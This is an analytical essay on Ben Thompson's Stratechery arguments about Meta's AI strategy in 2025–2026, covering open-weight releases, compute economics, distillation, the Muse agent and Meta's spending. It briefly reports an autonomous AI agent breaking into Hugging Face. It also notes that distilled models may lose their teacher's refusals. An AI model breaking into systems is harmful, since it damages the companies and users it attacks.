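Thompson argued in Stratechery in April 2026, the week after Muse Spark appeared, that Meta should release its strongest models. He began with the opportunity cost of compute, using Microsoft as an example. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had said that its cloud business would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some for its own products.

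Anthropic and OpenAI face a similar choice, because each chip can serve only businesses or consumers at any one time. Businesses pay well for AI agents that work without supervision, while consumers bring in less money. Meta had no cloud or enterprise business, so Thompson reasoned that it could serve consumers without giving up a more lucrative use of its chips.

A free frontier model would hurt the frontier labs in two ways. Their customers would have an alternative and would refuse to pay as much. The labs would also pay more for compute, because any company with chips could run the free model itself and would have less reason to rent those chips to them. Thompson expected the labs to find it even harder to justify spending scarce chips on the consumer market, "leaving it for Meta".

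These two effects push the labs in different directions. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs a lab $5 an hour and earns $10 from businesses or $6 from consumers. Serving consumers earns the lab $4 less than serving businesses, but still makes a $1 profit. Now suppose a free model cuts the business revenue to $8 and raises the chip's cost to $7. Serving consumers now earns only $2 less, which makes them relatively more attractive, but the lab loses $1 on every hour it serves them. Lower business prices alone could send the labs back towards consumers, so Thompson's conclusion depends on compute becoming more expensive, or on the labs needing large business profits to pay for their free users.

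Thompson's claim that Meta has no opportunity cost was also too strong. Zuckerberg had told him a year earlier that spare chips earned more in recommendations and ads. By July 2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark and, according to Thompson, computing capacity to Anthropic. Meta therefore gains from renting out chips when compute is expensive, but loses on selling its own model's answers when free models push prices down.

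### Three suppliers

Kimi K3, released with open weights on July 16, 2026, performed nearly as well as the best American models. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson argued that people were overreacting. Anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of research but still pays to run it. Kimi cost $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $15 per million written, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol. But Kimi reportedly used many more tokens per answer, which could cancel the saving.

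For many tasks several models can give an equally good answer, and Thompson expected such answers to become a commodity. All sellers of a commodity get about the same price, and the sellers with the lowest costs make the profit. He imagined three suppliers that can each produce 10 units, and buyers who want 25 units at $20:

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
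|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

The market needs some of C's output, so the price has to cover C's cost, but it leaves C nothing for its research or its debts, and C eventually goes bankrupt. Thompson thought Anthropic and OpenAI were probably in A's position, because they have the most efficient models, serve the most customers and have had the longest to cut costs at each level of capability. He doubted that the Chinese models were really cheaper to run. They only looked cheap because a shortage of compute let the American labs charge far more than their costs.

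The example leaves out the period before the price falls to $20. Suppose that during the shortage only A can supply good answers, and buyers bid the price up to $30. A makes $200 before research costs. Then new chips and free models bring in B and C, the price falls to $20, and A's profit halves to $100. If research costs $80, A still makes money, but if it costs $120, A loses $20. Companies that download their models don't pay for this research.

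Thompson expects spending on running models to grow much faster than spending on training, so once the labs have enough chips, they can profit from lower prices by selling more. In the example, if A doubles its capacity to 20 units and demand stays below 30 units, A and B can meet it without C, and the price falls towards $15. A then earns $5 on each of 20 units, or $100. The extra volume makes up for the lower price, but A still earns less than the $200 it made in the shortage.

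### Whether the two articles agree

In April Thompson wrote that open models would hurt the frontier labs more than anyone else, and in July he wrote that the labs would be fine. Both claims can be true. In the example, Supplier A loses half its profit, more than anyone else, but is still the most profitable company in the market.

Thompson's arguments conflict on how Meta would benefit from releasing its strongest models. In April he expected the labs to be under enough pressure to neglect consumers. But if they can thrive at lower prices, as he wrote in July, they can also afford to keep serving consumers, and OpenAI has every reason to do so with ChatGPT. He might answer that the April argument applies during the shortage and the July argument applies afterwards. Meta's advantage would then last only as long as the shortage. He also said in July that the shortage kept prices high, so a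 free model would have a limited effect on them until it ended.

An open Muse Spark would add little to the pressure on Anthropic's prices, because Chinese companies had already released free models that were better at coding, the work businesses pay the labs for most readily. Releasing Muse Wonder might add more, so April's argument supports releasing that model instead. Since July, the better reason for an open Muse Spark has been the one Thompson gave for American open models in general, which has little to do with Meta's profits.

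### American models, distillation and defence

Thompson believes open models are good for innovation, but he doesn't want American companies to depend on China for them. He thought they did so partly because American developers have to respect terms of service that forbid training on a frontier model's outputs, while Chinese developers can train on them anyway. Some American developers therefore train on Chinese open models, which were themselves trained on frontier models' outputs. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and using them to improve their own models.

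His remedy is a law declaring that collecting data to train a model is fair use, which would protect the labs from copyright claims. In exchange, the law would stop them from forbidding distillation, at least by American companies. He thinks distillation is nearly impossible to prevent, because it consists of asking a model questions. He also finds it odd for the labs to object, since they trained their own models on other people's writing.

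That objection has some force on fairness, but it does not settle the question of incentives. If competitors can quickly copy each advance, a lab earns less from making the next one, and the invented research bill above becomes harder to pay. Thompson is again relying on his belief that the labs will be fine. A distilled model also may not inherit its teacher's refusals, so the law would spread dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. The law would probably help Meta while it is behind and, if Meta moved ahead, weaken the protection it gets from keeping Muse Wonder closed. Zuckerberg has publicly taken a similar side. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported his complaint about American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes their doing so, so Meta does not seem to mind rivals copying a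 model that it has already surpassed.

Thompson's most concrete argument for openness is about cybersecurity, which he called the one good reason to fear Chinese models. An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team asked American frontier models for help, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead ran a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Thompson concluded that attackers will have capable models regardless, so defenders need the best ones too.

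The incident shows that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for publishing the best one, because attackers would get it on the same day. Thompson had supported using Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix bugs before attackers could exploit them, which requires a period when defenders have the model and attackers don't. He also wants looser restrictions on using the leading American models for cybersecurity. Limiting that access to verified defenders, a condition he does not propose, would help them without giving attackers the same access. Meta's ban on critical-infrastructure uses may exclude some of the defenders who most need an open American model, such as those who protect power grids.

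### Sharing superintelligence

Thompson's 2025 argument for building superintelligence rather than waiting for it assumed that whoever had it would not share it. Less than a year later, he advised Meta to share a model that he said "isn't state of the art". A leader would give up its advantage by publishing its model, but a company that is behind loses little and takes something away from the leaders.

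If that is the explanation, his advice is that Meta should be open only until it catches up, and then close its models as he expected everyone else to. Meta's promise to share superintelligence would then be weakest once Meta had built it. The public benefit that Thompson values, many AIs under many people's control, would depend on Meta or another developer being behind.

The Chinese releases also make his 2025 premise less convincing. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier and free to download within months. The gap could still matter a great deal if one company's AI began to improve itself quickly, but until then a company that waited would have had good models to use.

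Zuckerberg has the same problem. According to Kitson, he suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, and in his August essay he bases safety on a balance of power. Releasing an older model does less for that balance than releasing the current one. Meta could say it needs the delay for testing, which would be more credible if it announced in advance which tests Muse Wonder would have to pass and how long it would wait before releasing the weights.

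## Did the spending pay off?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Thompson went from doubting Meta's AI effort to praising it, with some reversals along the way. In judging the effort, he tends not to separate the questions of whether Meta caught up with the frontier labs, whether it needed its own model to do well, and whether its 2025 hires made the difference.

### From Sora to Muse

In autumn 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing them. Thompson preferred Vibes, but far more people liked Sora. In *The AI Slop Era Arrives*, a digest from that week, he told subscribers not to read his first two pieces on the apps.

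Thompson explained his mistake in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*. Sora let ordinary people make videos starring themselves and their friends. Instagram had moved from friends' posts towards entertainment from strangers, which left room for an app built around friends. Meta had responded to Snapchat and TikTok by adding Stories and Reels to Instagram, but Thompson doubted that it could respond to Sora the same way, because users might dislike AI videos mixed in with human ones and Meta's AI was behind OpenAI's and Google's.

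This threatened Thompson's case for free models, which assumed that much of what people made with AI would end up on Meta's apps. Sora let people make AI videos and watch them on OpenAI's app instead. The number of people using Meta's apps has not fallen since. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, up 3% in a year. But Thompson was worried about attention, and the number of users doesn't show how much time they spend on the apps.

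Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that Meta's shares plunged in late October 2025 after Zuckerberg said he would spend even more on AI. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that investors were punishing Meta for lacking "a clear product application for AI". The shares jumped 10.4% after the next results, according to Stansberry Research. The following spring, Wall Street "hated" Meta's results again, even though Stratechery rated its core business as more impressive than Google's. Google, though, was already making money from its AI investments, perhaps mostly from Anthropic.

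By then Meta had a new model, Muse Spark. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical reasoning, against 40.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to Analytics Drift. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta Strikes Back!* noted that only Claude 4.6 ranked above it for text and images on Arena, the renamed LMArena, but that it was well behind in coding. In April, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that Muse Spark was not state of the art but was "in the game", and that Zuckerberg had been right to rebuild. He added that with its own model, Meta did not have to worry about losing access to the frontier labs' models. That would be a reason to own even a fairly ordinary model.

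In July, Thompson wrote *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, the speech he wanted Zuckerberg to give on the next earnings call. The fictional Zuckerberg admits that his obsession with owning a platform led him to spend a fortune on virtual reality and neglect the advertising business. He justifies AI mainly by its value to the ad business, much as Thompson had in October 2024, and predicts that AI will create many more places to show ads. He leaves work and productivity uses to OpenAI and Anthropic.

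The speech also proposes that Meta rent out some of its chips on short contracts and take them back only when it could earn more by using them itself. If outsiders pay $4 an hour for a chip, for example, a Meta project that earns $3 an hour from it shouldn't get it. This rule works well for advertising, where Meta can measure the return quickly, but badly for research, because training a model earns nothing until there is a product. Applied strictly, it might have left the laboratory that made Muse without enough chips.

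After the real call, Thompson described the results in Stratechery in early August as "a bit disappointing" and Meta's promises about future AI products as "more disconcerting". He changed his mind five weeks later, when Meta launched one of those products.

### The Muse agent

Muse is a personal agent released in the United States on September 8, 2026. UncoverAlpha (2026), in *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram*, described how it works. Each user gets a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, where the agent can run day and night, using a browser and connections to email, calendars and shops. A second agent, Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or asks the user. The free version includes up to 100 million tokens a week, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. In a keynote quoted by Reece (2026) in *Muse’s mission*, Zuckerberg said he expects to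 profit later by "taking a small fee from transactions".

Two weeks after its launch, Muse was the most popular free iPhone app, ahead of ChatGPT (Revell, 2026, *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*). In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026), who had mocked Meta for months, called Muse "pretty great" but wondered whether people would keep using it.

Thompson (2026), in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, called agents "the ultimate Aggregators" and said that supplying them was the biggest prize in technology. The next day he wrote in Stratechery that Meta had a chance to own the consumer market for agents, and that its plan to sell to businesses was "a big mistake". This fits his April view that Meta's advantage was having no business customers competing for its chips. It fits less well with the July script, since an agent that sends emails and fills in forms is a productivity tool.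 The new advice keeps only the script's idea of serving people when they are off the clock. It would also have Meta give up revenue from business customers, which could arrive sooner than small fees on shopping.

Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks, so for now Muse can't earn a fee on purchases at America's largest online shop. Thompson thought Amazon and Meta could still reach a deal, and that Meta needed Walmart in the meantime.

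On October 28, after Meta's third-quarter results, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that Zuckerberg was "delivering on his promise" and that investors who believed in Muse had to support the spending on compute. Five days later he wrote that a Google earnings miss looked a lot like Facebook's, and he counted this in Google's favor. If disappointing results can be a sign of healthy ambition, some other test is needed to tell when the ambition has failed.

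### How close Meta got

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reviewed the laboratory's first year in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) were harder on Muse Spark than Thompson was. They pointed out that it trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models from about the same time, on most benchmarks. Llama 3 had led the open models when it came out, so in that sense Meta had gone backwards. The reviewers rated Muse Spark 1.1 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 for general agent work and did not plan to move any of their own work to it.

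They were still optimistic, because they thought Meta's rate of progress mattered more than its current position ("the slope, not the intercept"). They considered Meta the only cloud-scale company or new lab on course to be world class in data, talent and compute, and thought it had the best chance of catching OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if all went well, they did not expect it to catch up before the end of 2026.

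Meta's spending had not paid off by November 2026. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in Meta's October results (Meta, 2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That 21-point gap makes it hard to call Muse Wonder a frontier model, though Meta's best model may be somewhat closer, because the score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full.

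Muse Ember may matter more to Meta's business than Wonder does. It scored 36, about four-fifths of Wonder's score, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost per task. A company giving an agent away to millions of people needs a cheap model that can do household chores more than it needs the best one. Rodriguez (2026) likewise thought Meta might be the favourite in apps and agents, but found little evidence that it could compete at making models.

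### Whether Meta needed its own model

Meta's advertising business did not need a competitive AI model to grow. Revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta's newest model was still the failed Llama 4. It rose 33% in the first quarter of 2026, which ended before Muse Spark came out, according to Belcourt's *META* (2026), which credits the systems Meta uses to choose ads. Those systems use many AI chips, but they don't depend on a chatbot that can compete with Claude.

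The case is stronger for the Muse agent. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models end to end to be good personal agents, with particular attention to images and video. His favourite test is to have Muse watch him practise mixed martial arts and coach him between rounds, which gives it less than a minute to process the video and reply.

Cost is a better reason for Meta to have its own model. UncoverAlpha calculated that the free weekly allowance would cost about $155 at Meta's list price for Muse Spark 1.3, assuming that 90% of the tokens are input. The same tokens would cost $750 at OpenAI's list price for Sol. Few people will use the whole allowance, and Meta could negotiate a discount, but if it relied on Sol, a competitor would control the largest cost of its free product.

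However, Meta could have avoided that risk without training a model, by running an open one on its own chips, and the Chinese models were good enough. UncoverAlpha, though enthusiastic about Muse, estimates that a personal agent is 90% integrations, distribution and surrounding software and only 10% intelligence, and concludes that Meta "doesn't need a frontier model" for it. Using a Chinese model to handle Americans' email and credit cards would have been politically awkward, and Meta couldn't have counted on the developer to keep releasing new open models. So Meta had good reason to want a capable model under its own control, but the agent's early success does not show that it had to try to build a frontier model.

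### What the hires changed

In October 2025 Zuckerberg claimed to have built "the lab with the highest talent density in the industry", as PPC Land reported. Kan and colleagues list later recruits including Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch and three early employees from Thinking Machines. In April 2026 Meta hired three people from OpenAI's compute team, one of whom had quit by July over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group.

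Kan and colleagues warned that letting top researchers leave could be close to a death sentence for the laboratory. Tulloch has since left, but one departure is far from an exodus, and Wang was still in charge in the autumn. Muse Spark appeared about nine months after the rebuild began. New leadership probably did help, since Meta had plenty of chips when Llama 4 failed, and SemiAnalysis blamed that failure mostly on bad technical choices and the lack of anyone with the authority to settle them.

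Meta was also expanding its training data and computing power at the same time. Frontier labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks and a checker rewards the successful attempts. Good tasks are scarce and expensive. Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write them full-time and began recording employees' screens, because recordings of real office work make the tasks more realistic. For comparison, Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such data, logged expert hours equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers in the second quarter. Meta was also building five data-center clusters of more than a gigawatt each, and SemiAnalysis projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year.

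The Chinese laboratories had far less compute and no reputation for nine-figure pay packages, yet their models still beat Muse Spark on most benchmarks. Meta clearly needed a different team and different management after Llama 4, but it's much less clear that it needed those particular people at those prices.

### What the money has earned

Meta's revenue and its planned spending have both risen since the rebuild:

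| Quarter | Revenue | Forecast for 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $51.2 billion, up 26% | Over $100 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | $59.9 billion, up 24% | $115–135 billion |
| First, 2026 | $56.3 billion, up 33% | $125–145 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $59.4 billion from ads alone | $130–145 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $64.6 billion, up 26% | $135–145 billion |

Growth was the same before Muse as after it, which is a reason to doubt that Muse helped. But keeping up that rate gets harder as a company grows, so AI may still deserve some credit. In Newsday, the analyst Debra Aho Williamson argued in 2025 that growth of 26% showed Meta's use of AI in advertising was working. In October 2025, though, Thompson had warned that Meta's growth was "not entirely organic". Meta was pushing more short videos, which people find hard to stop watching, and showing more ads. The next quarter's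 figures fit that account. Cybart, in *Meta 4Q25 Earnings Results*, reported that the number of ads shown rose 18% while revenue rose 24%, which means revenue per ad grew only about 5%. But better recommendations could also have kept people watching, so we can't use these figures to separate the two explanations.

The costs are easier to see. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $31 billion in the second quarter and $19.4 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the money left after that spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion in a year. A $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health reduced profit, but without it Meta's operating margin would still have dropped from 40% to about 35%. Free cash flow had already fallen to $784 million in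 the second quarter, before Meta agreed to the settlement.

Shareholders have gained little so far. A share cost $566.98 on June 12, according to MarketBeat, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that the stock was up 5.7% for the year by October 21. Meta plans to issue a new class of shares in January 2027 to help pay for investment, acquisitions and staff. These shares will carry no votes, so Zuckerberg will keep his control of the company.

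The return on the superintelligence effort itself depends heavily on Muse. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the app's use at the start of October. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Some of that growth came from advertising. An estimated 39% of Meta's own ad spending in October went to Muse, according to Sensor Tower figures in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Thirty percent of new users were still using the app seven days later.

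*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps, which earn about $67 a year from each daily user. If Meta took 1% of each purchase, someone on the free version would have to spend $6,700 a year through Muse to match that. An American would have to spend more, because Americans are worth more than the average user to advertisers.

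Subscriptions could bring in more. UncoverAlpha imagines 1% of Meta's daily users paying an average of $30 a month, or about $13 billion a year in total. Meta's capital spending will be roughly $68 billion higher in 2026 than in 2025, and if the equipment lasts six years, that increase alone costs about $11 billion a year. The subscriptions would just about cover it, but would take 36 million paying customers, more than three times the number of accounts Muse had in October. On the October call, Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse ten times more compute-efficient within a year and expected large profits within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).
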